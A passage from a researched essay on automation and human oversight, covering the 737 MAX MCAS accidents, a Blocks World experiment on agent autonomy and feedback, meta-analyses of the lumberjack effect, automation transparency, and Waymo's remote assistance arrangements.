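But evidence that a crew could have recovered does not show that crews usually would. Three crews met this fault in airline service, and only one landed, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to establish a success rate, but they do not suggest that pilots were a dependable safeguard. In 2019 the NTSB itself had found that Boeing tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS commands without simulating the sensor failure behind them, so the pilots in those tests did not have to work out what was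 wrong while the control column shook and the airspeed readings disagreed.

Others regard the accidents as the result of ordinary engineering mistakes. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) considers the hypothesis that flaws in software engineering played a critical role and describes four possible ones. Bergstra and Burgess reasoned as outsiders from public claims, so these are suggestions for an investigation rather than findings. In the simplest version of this view, the mistake was that MCAS did not compare the two sensors and switch itself off when they disagreed. Doing so would almost certainly have prevented both accidents.

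Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods for using several sensors were available. They object to treating each accident as a separate defect with its own repair, because the next machine to be wrong, strong and silent will get its bad data from somewhere else. The Amsterdam accident partly supports them. It involved a failed altimeter and an automatic throttle, so a better angle-of-attack system would have made no difference. But comparing the two altimeters could have prevented it, which supports the engineers. Dekker had studied the crew's part in that accident for the Dutch Safety Board, so it does not independently confirm his theory.

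Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not always which one, so the safe response is often to turn the function off. The pilots then have to fly without it and need to know that it is off. A second sensor would have fixed the fault in MCAS, but the crew would still have had to make sense of a shaking control column and two different airspeed readings.

The three explanations conflict less than they seem to in the public argument. Bad data set off MCAS, the system's design made the consequences severe, and the crew's actions affected whether they could recover. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and thought Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident. Dekker and Woods make the best case for looking beyond the sensor, because they explain why nobody had prepared the crews to supervise MCAS.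 Boeing had not treated it as critical to safety, so there seemed little need for a second sensor, an alert or training.

### What the redesign changed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months. In a 2019 statement, Boeing said that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a wrong angle-of-attack reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not overcome it with the control column. The last two changes reduce MCAS's authority even if the comparison between the sensors fails.

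Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the checklist for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors to send pilots to the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the FAA required the alert for disagreeing sensors to work on every MAX.

Boeing said the software changes would prevent the flight-control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. That is a reasonable claim about MCAS, but the stall warning on each side still depends on that side's sensor. One bad sensor can therefore still make the column shake just after take-off, even though MCAS now compares the sensors.

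## An experiment with a faultless but silent partner

The crew of flight 302 had to deal with a wrong input as well as missing information. Most accidents with automation combine the two, so it is hard to tell from them how much harm a lack of feedback does on its own. In a laboratory, researchers can remove the errors. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, paired people with a software agent that acted as a player in a computer game, and made sure it never made a mistake. They gave the agent more independence in steps and measured how well each pair did.

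Johnson and Bradshaw also co-wrote *Seven Deadly Myths*, which argued that a capable machine can still burden its team. Their experiment tested part of that argument.

### Blocks World for Teams

The game has nine rooms of coloured blocks and a drop zone, where two players have to deliver blocks in a set order of colours. The players cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room he is in. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), which also uses the game, describes the other rules. A player can carry only one block at a time, and a room or the drop zone can hold only one player. A bar on the screen shows both players which colours the team has delivered. A block disappears if a player drops it in a hall or delivers it when a different colour is due.

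Johnson and colleagues based the agent's method on the way most people played, so that its partners could easily predict what it would do. The agent remembered every room it had visited and what was there. The person moved his own figure around the rooms and gave the agent commands. The commands he could use depended on the agent's level of autonomy.

| Level | What the person told the agent to do | What the agent decided | When the agent reported |
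|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing | After each step |
| 2 | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing | After each sequence |
| 3 | Find or deliver a particular colour | Which room to search | After finding or delivering the colour |
| 4 | Achieve the whole goal | Which room to search, which colour to take, and whether to search or deliver | After achieving the goal |

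At every level, the agent reported only that it had finished what the person had told it to do. It did not report where it was, what it had seen or what it would do next.

Johnson and colleagues wanted to rule out two familiar problems. People could not trust the agent too much, because it made no errors. They also could not underuse it by steering it one step at a time, because each level of independence offered only the most powerful commands available. As the agent became more independent, it should take less work to manage but also become more opaque. The researchers predicted that the team would improve at first, then get worse once the loss of awareness outweighed the saving in work.

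### Less work and less awareness

The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology. They practised until they could manage a simplified game, then played once at each level and ranked the levels.

As the agent became more independent, the students found it less demanding to work with but felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. The researchers checked the students' rankings of the four levels of independence with the Friedman test, which measures how consistently people put several things in the same order. With 24 people and four levels, the statistic is 0 if the average ranks are all equal and 72 if everyone gives the same order. A value above 7.8 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The result was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, so the students agreed more about losing track of the agent than about finding it less demanding.

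The evidence that the team performed worse is much weaker. The average time to finish the game turned upward at level 4, as predicted, but the differences between levels were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues attributed this to the variation between games, which was about 160 seconds, while a coordination error might waste only 30 seconds.

They also noted that 20 of the 24 participants (83 percent) were not fastest at level 4. This is weak evidence against level 4. If the level made no difference, each of the four levels would be fastest for about a quarter of the participants, so about 18 people would not be fastest at level 4. Chance alone would produce 20 or more roughly one time in four.

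The players lost ten boxes, five at level 4 and three at level 1. The agent made no mistakes, so all the losses were due to human error. The heavy workload probably caused the losses at level 1. Level 4 had the lightest workload, and the researchers attributed its losses to opacity. Their explanation is plausible, but ten lost boxes in 96 games are too few to support it well. If all four levels were equally risky, five or more of the ten losses would fall at level 4 about 8 percent of the time.

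Two other measures fit the explanation better. The players spent time holding blocks of the same colour almost only at level 4, and the agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often at that level than at any other. The agent also spent much less time idle as its independence increased, but the games did not become reliably shorter, so some of its extra activity evidently did not help the team.

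When asked which team had performed best, 63 percent of the students chose level 3 and only 17 percent chose level 4. They also most wanted to play with the level 3 agent again, a statistically significant preference. One student described that agent as "automatic, but still have control". Another called it the cleverest, although the level 4 agent could do more.

### How two competent players get in each other's way

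A made-up game at level 4 shows how this can happen. Suppose the team needs a red block and then a blue one. The person gives the agent its single command and goes to a room on the left, while the agent goes to one on the right. Each finds and picks up a red block. Both choices are sensible, because the team needs red and the bar on the screen will not change until somebody delivers a red block.

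They carry their blocks towards the drop zone. The person delivers his first, and the bar now shows that the team needs blue. The agent's red block is useless, so the agent has wasted its search and most of its walk. It has to get rid of the block before it can carry anything else.

Both players now start looking for a blue block. Each has searched one room but has no record of which room the other has searched. Both are near the drop zone, so they may well pick the same room if each goes to the nearest one it has not searched. The agent gets there first, and the person has to wait outside.

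He gains nothing by waiting, because the agent will take any blue block in the room, and if there is none, he has no need to search there. He could work this out and go elsewhere only if he knew that the agent was looking for blue and had not already searched that room.

At level 3, the person could have told the agent to find a red block and looked for a blue one himself. Because he had given the instruction, he would have known what the agent was looking for, and the two would have been unlikely to carry the same colour even if the agent reported nothing until it found the block. Sarter and Woods had described the same advantage in older automation that changed modes only on command.

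The agent lacked information too. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that the level 3 agent chose rooms without the information that the person would have used, so it might search a room that the person had just left. The person also had no way to tell the agent what he had seen.

### Independence or silence?

The experiment changed the agent's independence and its feedback together. The agent reported when it completed a command, so longer commands meant fewer reports. Going by the list of commands, if the agent found a block in the third room it searched and delivered it, the person would get about 11 reports at level 1, five at level 2 and three at level 3. At level 4, the person would get no reports until the team had delivered every block, but would see the bar change after each delivery.

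The students may have lost track of the agent because it made more decisions, because it reported less often, or both. These two changes are confounded, meaning that they occurred together and their effects cannot be separated. Level 4 also left the students little ability to redirect the agent once it had started, so they may have preferred level 3 as much for its better directability as for its better feedback.

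Johnson and colleagues left out the coordination support on purpose, and they claimed only that more autonomy can make a team worse when designers neglect how its members depend on each other. Their results support the part about opacity. If designers make a machine more independent and keep the same rule for when it reports, its partners will probably find it harder to follow. This warning is realistic because an engineer can easily automate another decision without thinking about what the person used to learn by making it.

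Norman's comparison of the autopilot with a talkative first officer suggests that an independent machine need not be opaque if it gives suitable feedback, and these results do not show otherwise. Testing his view in this game would require two versions of the agent at both level 3 and level 4, one silent and one that announced what it was carrying and where it was going. If the announcements prevented the duplicated work at level 4, silence would be the main cause; otherwise, the transfer of decisions would be a more likely one.

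Even the evidence that opacity rose comes from what people said after playing all four versions, when they could probably guess what the researchers expected. The counts of blocked doorways and duplicate colours do not have that weakness. But the agent chose its own colour only at level 4, so the experiment in effect allowed duplicate colours only at that level, and the researchers acknowledged that the result was no surprise.

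### Partners that report

Johnson and colleagues also ran the game with only people, to see what they would say to one another. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. As the required order of the blocks became more complex, they tried to coordinate more often. Updates on their progress and on what was in the rooms usually made up about 60 percent of their communication, though the game didn't strictly require any of them. When the players depended little on each other, they mostly discussed where the blocks were and who would do what. In the more complex games, progress updates became the most common type of message.

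This gives some idea of what the silent agent left out. It does not show that talking improved the players' results, because they could talk in every game.

Harbers and colleagues came closer to building the missing partner. Their agent announced what it saw and did, and used what the person told it. If the person said they were going to search a room, the agent left that room alone. If they said they would deliver a block, it moved on to the next colour. Sixteen people played two games with this agent, and in one of them it also gave its reasons. For example, it would say it was going to a room to search for an orange block, instead of naming only the room as it did in the other game.

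The explanations did not make the teams faster, as they took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without. But the players said they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it gave explanations, rating this at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1 when it didn't. Ten of the 16 players thought the agent gave too little information without explanations, and only one thought so with them.

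Harbers and colleagues had expected explanations to help, and suggested several reasons why they hadn't. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as it saved. The task was also simple enough for players to work out most of the agent's reasons from its actions. Some players mixed up similar colours, and luck affected how quickly they found the blocks, which could have hidden a small benefit.

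The agent reported its observations and actions in both games, so the experiment compared good feedback with slightly better feedback. Without a silent agent for comparison, it is not evidence against feedback in general. It does show that people can feel better informed without performing better. The players' ratings of their own performance were also a poor guide to how well they had done, which weakens the evidence from the Delft students who judged level 3 to be the best team.

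In a later experiment, described in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) had 72 people carry out simulated search and rescue tasks with a virtual robot. Depending on the group, the robot was silent, reported its actions, reported and explained them, or adjusted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure.

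In general, people trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and the researchers found no evidence that communication increased people's workload. Explanations also made people rely on the robot more, which is useful only if the robot is reliable. When the person and the robot depended heavily on each other, only the robot that always explained itself gave people better situation awareness than the silent one. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

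These studies fill part of the gap left by the Delft experiment because they vary communication directly. Like the experiments with vibrating signals, they support Norman's view of feedback. But the gains in trust and understanding do not show that a talking robot would have rescued more people, especially since Harbers and colleagues found that understanding improved but speed did not.

A useful partner also has to select what to report, because sharing more information doesn't always help. Verhagen and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Sun and Miller, who used a version of the block game in which some actions needed two players. Teams did better when the agent shared only its goals than when it also shared its knowledge of the rooms.

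### Coactive design

The researchers' remedy for an opaque partner is coactive design, which means designing a machine's abilities around the ways it and its human partners will depend on each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) calls this interdependence and divides it into two kinds. A dependency is hard if the team cannot do the job without it, as when a robot that cannot carry an injured adult needs help. Soft dependencies offer a chance to do the job better. Either player in the block game could deliver every block alone, but they could save time by telling each other which rooms they had searched.

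Solving one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who needs help finding the way and gets a guide dog. The person now needs to be able to control where the dog goes. Similarly, an agent that chooses its own colour relieves its partner of a decision but creates a need to tell him which colour it has chosen.

Coactive design requires designers to provide for observability, predictability and directability. Predictability is how well a partner can anticipate the machine's next actions, and it is part of observability in the broader sense. In the invented game, the agent could make itself observable by announcing that it was carrying a red block, and predictable by naming the room it planned to search next. It would be directable if the person could tell it to leave the blue block to him.

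The agent must be able to act on that instruction, so adding a message to the screen would not be enough. An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also called *Coactive Design*, makes this point about any help that partners offer each other. For a person to help a robot choose its route, the robot's route-planning program must be able to accept outside guidance. The paper compares this with music, where playing a part in a duet differs from playing the same piece alone. The researchers therefore want designers to consider these needs from the beginning, before building a machine that can only work alone.

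The approach also rejects the idea that designers can find the right amount of autonomy on a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's well-known 1978 scale, derived from work on underwater robots, runs from a machine that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues objected that such scales mix different things, because making a decision differs in kind from carrying out an action. A year later, they used the same scale to help rank the agents in their own experiment, but the results support their objection. Choosing a room and choosing a colour are both decisions, but only the choice of colour led the players to carry the same block.

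Johnson and colleagues present their results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge as evidence for the method. In the challenge, 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks with simulated disaster-response robots. This is a harder test than a block game. But because the teams could differ in skill, software and much else besides their approach to design, a good result would show that coactive design can work in a demanding project, not that it works better than the alternatives.

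These sources are also not very independent of each other, because Johnson and Bradshaw worked on the block experiment, the coactive design papers and the study by Harbers and colleagues. However, that study reported a result that contradicted its hypothesis, which makes it more credible.

### When the partner could work alone

A supporter of greater autonomy could instead conclude from the Delft experiment that the person might have left the level 4 agent to work alone and done something else. The agent could finish the game without help, and teams with it were not significantly slower than teams with the other agents. The experiment did not count the time this would save, because the person had to keep playing, and it did not measure how quickly the agent would have finished on its own.

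Verhagen and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that teams performed worse and people had a higher workload when the person and the robot depended heavily on each other than when they divided the work. If coordination takes a lot of effort, designers can sometimes avoid it by separating the tasks. In the block game, the person might deliver the first, third and fifth colours while the agent delivered the rest, so they would stop carrying the same colour without needing to communicate.

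A fixed division like this suits a partner that never fails and a task that does not change. If the agent could not find its colour, the person would see only that the next block had not arrived. He would not know whether the agent was stuck, lost or about to deliver it, and he might have to search the same rooms again. The Delft experiment shows how a team can waste effort without any brittleness. Because its agent was faultless, the experiment could not measure the effects of such a failure, including how quickly a person could take over from an opaque partner.

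People may also want a partner to collaborate with them, not just act independently. Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, had 94 people work with agents that had no, partial or high autonomy. Participants felt more like part of a team with the partly autonomous agent than with the one that had no autonomy, but high autonomy made no further difference. The researchers describe this pattern as an inverted U, although the result fits a levelling-off better than a decline. Participants' comments suggested that once an agent had some autonomy, collaboration mattered more than further independence. This agrees with the Delft students' preferences, but it concerns people's perceptions of their partner rather than how well they work with it.

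## Does more automation make failures harder to handle? The pooled studies

The agent in the Delft experiment never failed, so its partners never had to take over. To learn how well people take over, researchers have to let a machine work for a while and then make it fail. Endsley and Kiris did this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995).

### Taking over from an expert system

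Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions and varied how much of each decision was left to an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. The levels ranged from participants deciding without help to the system deciding alone. In between, the system advised them, acted only with their approval, or acted unless they vetoed its choice. Then the system failed and participants had to decide for themselves. The researchers measured how long they took and tested their situation awareness.

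Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping some control over the decisions reduced the loss of awareness.

The researchers considered several possible causes, including fading skills, complacency and changes in feedback. They thought the most likely one was the shift from active to passive processing: people who weigh the options themselves understand the situation better than people who watch a machine do it. This challenges Norman's view that poor feedback is the problem. Even if an autopilot kept a captain well informed with frequent reports, he might understand less than if he were flying the aircraft himself.

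One experiment cannot settle this, and later ones had different results. In 1999, Endsley and David Kaber studied a different task and found that situation awareness tended to rise with automation.

### Eighteen experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the "lumberjack effect" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). This is the idea that more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave people worse off when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The main support for it is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

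The experiments involved very different tasks, so the researchers ranked the machines within each experiment by degree of automation. They distinguished four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might point out abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or reaches a later one. The scale cannot rank a machine that makes the whole diagnosis against one that only suggests treatments, but none of the 18 experiments required such a comparison.

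Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the results too, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is +1 if an outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. If performance is best with the most automated of three machines and tied between the other two, the correlation is 0.82, however large the advantage is.

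| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 |

The benefit in routine use is well supported, since chance would produce a result this strong less than once in a thousand times. The evidence for the other findings is weaker. The researchers reported a probability of 0.03 for the result after breakdowns and 0.05 for situation awareness, but they used one-sided tests, which count only chance results in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would double these figures to 0.06 and 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. For workload they reported 0.056, but their test statistic corresponds to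 about 0.11.

They concluded that the results "fairly conclusively confirm the lumberjack hypothesis", though they urged caution about situation awareness. That conclusion is too strong for the half of the hypothesis about failures. The evidence leans towards that half, but four of the nine experiments on failures did not show the expected loss.

Later research on partly automated cars is also mixed. Some studies found a workload similar to manual driving, and others did not (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

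### When the machine chooses the action

The researchers found the sharpest loss where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared machines on either side of this boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90.

Their explanation resembles the one from 1995. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, so operators who choose their own actions should keep a better grasp of the situation. This explanation fits the Blocks World result, where players began duplicating work once the agent chose its own colours. The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a takeover matters. But they found no safe middle level, because each increase in automation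 seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk.

Very little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. In the researchers' own table, only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown, −0.82 and −1. Manzey and Onnasch worked on both of those experiments as well as the meta-analysis. The researchers also found the pattern only when they searched the data for factors that might matter. The pattern is a plausible hypothesis, but designers should not treat it as an established boundary.

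### Nuclear operators in a simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), objected that the meta-analysis provided little evidence about complex work. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and their results formed no clear pattern. They also cited a report for the US aviation regulator that found several airlines had based policies on fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways that do not fit on a single scale.

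The lack of a pattern among the four experiments is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. Many of their results are zeros, which mean only that the researchers found no significant difference. One experiment had just three people at each level of automation, so even a large effect could have failed to reach significance.

Jamieson and Skraaning had better evidence of their own. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested professional operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews used a computer system that runs the plant's operating procedures, with four degrees of automation, one of them manual.

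In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small valves that control the larger relief valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew could solve this by closing a second valve, the block valve. Later, a disturbance in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system into use again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.

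The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators felt they cooperated less well with the more automated versions and were more out of the loop.

### The dispute over the stuck valve

Wickens and colleagues replied that, to test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters should have made the procedure system fail. The valve stuck, but the procedure system did not break down or give bad advice. A working system that helps people manage faults could well help more as it becomes more capable.

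Wickens and colleagues also criticised how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had few crews and did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off between routine use and failure. Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own ratings deserved more weight because those ratings agreed with the theory.

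Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection that they had too little data by adding data from two more scenarios. They still found no effect on response time or task performance, and calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting one. That figure depends on how large an effect they assumed. The extra data also could not make the event more surprising. A relief valve stuck in every scenario of the original study, so the crews had reason to expect it after the first one. Even so, they did not simply repeat the solution, and some never found it.

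The experiment is reasonable evidence that more automation need not make a trained crew worse at handling a fault in the plant. It gives little information about what would happen if the crew lost the automation or if it misled them.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "failure". Jamieson and Skraaning listed an experiment under routine performance in 2018, but in the 2020 paper they counted what appears to be the same experiment as performance during a failure. They later proposed a broader definition, which Cooke outlines in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*. It includes faults in the automation itself, such as a controller losing power; failures that arise when the automation works as designed but receives bad data from another part of the system, as with MCAS; and breakdowns in how people and automation work together, such as the mode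 confusion near Bangalore.

Fifteen commentaries followed, including *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*. Endsley agreed with most of Wickens's criticisms but accepted that the stuck valve represented many real failures. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed another classification and argued that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as an automation failure. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) stresses what crews can learn from the interface, including in accidents where the automation performs as designed.

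In the meta-analysis, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, which makes it fairly clear that the machine has stopped, much as Bainbridge wanted. But the Royal Majesty's autopilot kept steering and MCAS kept trimming, and much of the danger came from the time people needed to realise that a working machine was wrong. The correlation of −0.34 leaves out that danger. Experiments on driving have the same gap. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 and found only two in which working automation failed because of a problem elsewhere in the system.

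People may also respond differently to a machine they regard as more independent. Cooke describes an experiment in which teams took photographs with a remotely piloted aircraft. Each team had two participants and a supposedly autonomous teammate, played by a person following the researchers' instructions. When a display lost location data, the participants worked around it by passing information to each other. When the "autonomous" teammate failed, they either kept repeating their request or gave up and missed the photograph. Some thought the mistake must be their own, because the AI should know the task better than they did.

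### A break-even calculation

Automation may still be worth having even if it makes failures worse. Suppose that, compared with doing the job by hand, the gain is G each time the automation works and the loss is L each time it fails. If it fails with probability p, the average gain per use is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive as long as p is below G/(G + L).

The figures in this example are invented. An automatic controller saves a chemical plant £100 on every batch. When it fails, the plant spills £300 of product a minute until the operator stops it. With good feedback, the operator notices within a minute and stops the spill two minutes later, so the loss, L, is £900. The controller saves money overall if it fails on fewer than 10 percent of batches (100/1,000).

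Now suppose the same controller gives him almost no feedback. He notices the spill after 25 minutes, and because his picture of the plant is out of date, he needs another eight to find the cause and stop it. L is now 33 minutes at £300 a minute, or £9,900, so the controller pays only if it fails on fewer than 1 percent of the batches. It is as reliable as before and saves as much when it works, but it can fail only a tenth as often before it stops paying for itself.

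The calculation can also help in choosing between two degrees of automation. A more advanced controller might save £150 a batch when it works and cost £2,850 when it fails. It beats working by hand if it fails on fewer than 5 percent of batches. But compared with the simpler controller that has good feedback, it saves only £50 more when it works and costs £1,950 more when it fails. If both fail equally often, the advanced one is better only if the failure rate is below 50/2,000, or 2.5 percent.

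This supports greater autonomy when failures are rare. At one failure in 10,000 batches, the advanced controller gains about £149.70 a batch on average, and the simpler one gains £99.90. A designer who rejected the extra automation because its failures were worse would give up money on nearly every batch.

The inputs are hard to find in real cases. The meta-analysis recorded the direction of effects but not their size, so it does not provide G or L. If a machine's failures are hard to see, its owners will also underestimate p, and may think they are below the threshold when they are not. An average is a poor guide when a single failure could kill people or bankrupt the company.

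In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found benefits in more realistic work, railway traffic control. As automation increased, perceived workload fell in both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. They thought this made a strong case for automation, though a middle level might achieve much of the benefit at lower cost. Because disruption on the railway is different from a failure of the automation, these results show more about G than about L.

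### Making the automation more transparent

If failures are harder to handle when a machine gives people little feedback, designers should be able to help by showing more of what the machine is doing. Researchers call this automation transparency. A common scheme has three levels: the machine's goals, the reasons for its actions, and the predicted results, including how uncertain they are.

Reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), Sargent and colleagues (2023) and van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) indicate that transparency can improve situation awareness and people's use of automation, including how well they recover when it fails. Transparency can also raise trust without measurably increasing workload, as in Verhagen and colleagues' rescue tasks.

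In several of these experiments, people managed uncrewed vehicles, and the automation gave bad advice because it had not accounted for something such as fog, low fuel or a change in the commander's intentions. The sensors were accurate and the program worked as designed. A person who could see the basis for the advice had a good chance of noticing what had been left out. Transparency might help less when the data are false. A display that fully explained MCAS would have shown a sensible response to a very high angle of attack. Knowing what was moving the stabiliser would have helped the pilots greatly, but they would still have had to work out that the angle reading was false.

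In some experiments, extra information made no measurable difference. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits from making the automation of individual plant components more transparent. They could not reproduce these benefits in a third experiment, where the automation took control of carrying out procedures. They advised caution about extending the principle to more agent-like automation, where good feedback is most necessary because the automation acts more independently. The 2014 meta-analysis also found no sign that better displays reduced the effect of a failure, but it included too few experiments to detect such a benefit reliably.

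Showing people more information therefore seems to help when it lets them see what the machine has missed and they can take it in while there is still time to act. A long account of every step may meet neither condition. The passive processing that Endsley and Kiris suspected would also remain, because people can read a machine's reasons without having to make the choice themselves.

### Students, professionals and rare failures

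A student who has practised a laboratory task for an hour has less skill than a reactor operator, and also has no colleagues, no written procedures and little to lose. The meta-analysis found no difference between experiments with students and those with experts, but only three experiments tested experts on work they knew, which is too few to show that these differences don't matter.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, dealt with this problem in another set of studies. It ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, a step the meta-analysis did not include. This two-stage design is a sensible way to use students, since researchers can find effects cheaply with a large group and then test whether they hold for trained people.

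Failures are also far more frequent in the laboratory than in real operations. Participants usually face several in a session, and although they often miss the first, they get better at detecting later ones. An operator whose automation has worked for years may be much less ready for a failure than a student who saw one ten minutes ago, so in this respect experiments probably understate the danger.

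In another respect they may overstate it, because experimenters often make failures occur at random, so participants cannot learn which conditions cause them. Experienced operators do learn this. Woods and Sarter, for example, found that airline pilots passed on cautions about particular modes. Researchers do not know which of the two errors is larger, so they cannot simply adjust the laboratory results up or down.

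Accident records come from real work but have no comparison group. Gawron (2019) listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and Endsley classified 58 percent of them as cases in which people were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. This is good evidence that experienced professionals have these problems too. It does not show that the problems get worse with more automation, because the list omits flights in which crews handled a failure well.

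A better test would give trained crews one unexpected failure of the automation itself and compare several degrees of automation. Each crew could take part only once, because afterwards it would be watching for another failure. With 20 crews at each of four degrees, the test would need 80 crews, ten times as many as Jamieson and Skraaning had.

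## Robotaxis and their remote assistants: the San Francisco blackout and an Austin school bus

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car encounters something ambiguous, its software can send a question to a remote assistant, a person in an office who gives the car advice or information without steering it. Unlike the reactor crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator, who sat in front of one plant for the whole session, remote assistants do not watch any particular car. They have seen nothing of the journey before the question arrives, so they begin each task out of the loop.

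### How a car gets advice

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car might query a remote assistant about which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The assistant might answer the query, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for the car to evaluate.

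The car makes the final decision and can reject a remote assistant's advice. It keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that answers take seconds on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. The company also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said nobody had used it outside training.

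An assistant therefore has a fairly good view of one car, but only after the car has requested help. Assistants do not watch for cars that are making a mistake, so the arrangement depends on the car detecting its own uncertainty. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to request help. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because the software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

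Other companies divide the work differently. Zoox, which Amazon owns, told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on seven companies' answers to his questions.

How much of the driving the assistants do depends partly on how driving is defined. Waymo says the car is always in charge of the driving task. The safety critic Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that in saying this Waymo does not deny that a person performs some of the task. His objection is reasonable, because a human driver judges which lane the cones close as well as turning the wheel.

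### Seventy assistants

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Roughly half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October. Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If 70 assistants still served the October fleet, each would have about 57 cars, but the February staffing figure may be out of date.

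Markey's office complained that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that requests per mile were falling. Its other figures still put an upper limit on the time its assistants could spend helping. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and Waymo's cars were giving 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants never paused, they could spend less than two minutes on the average ride, which covered about ten miles, including empty driving. Remote workers therefore cannot be driving the cars most of the way, unless the company has misstated its numbers.

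### The traffic lights go out

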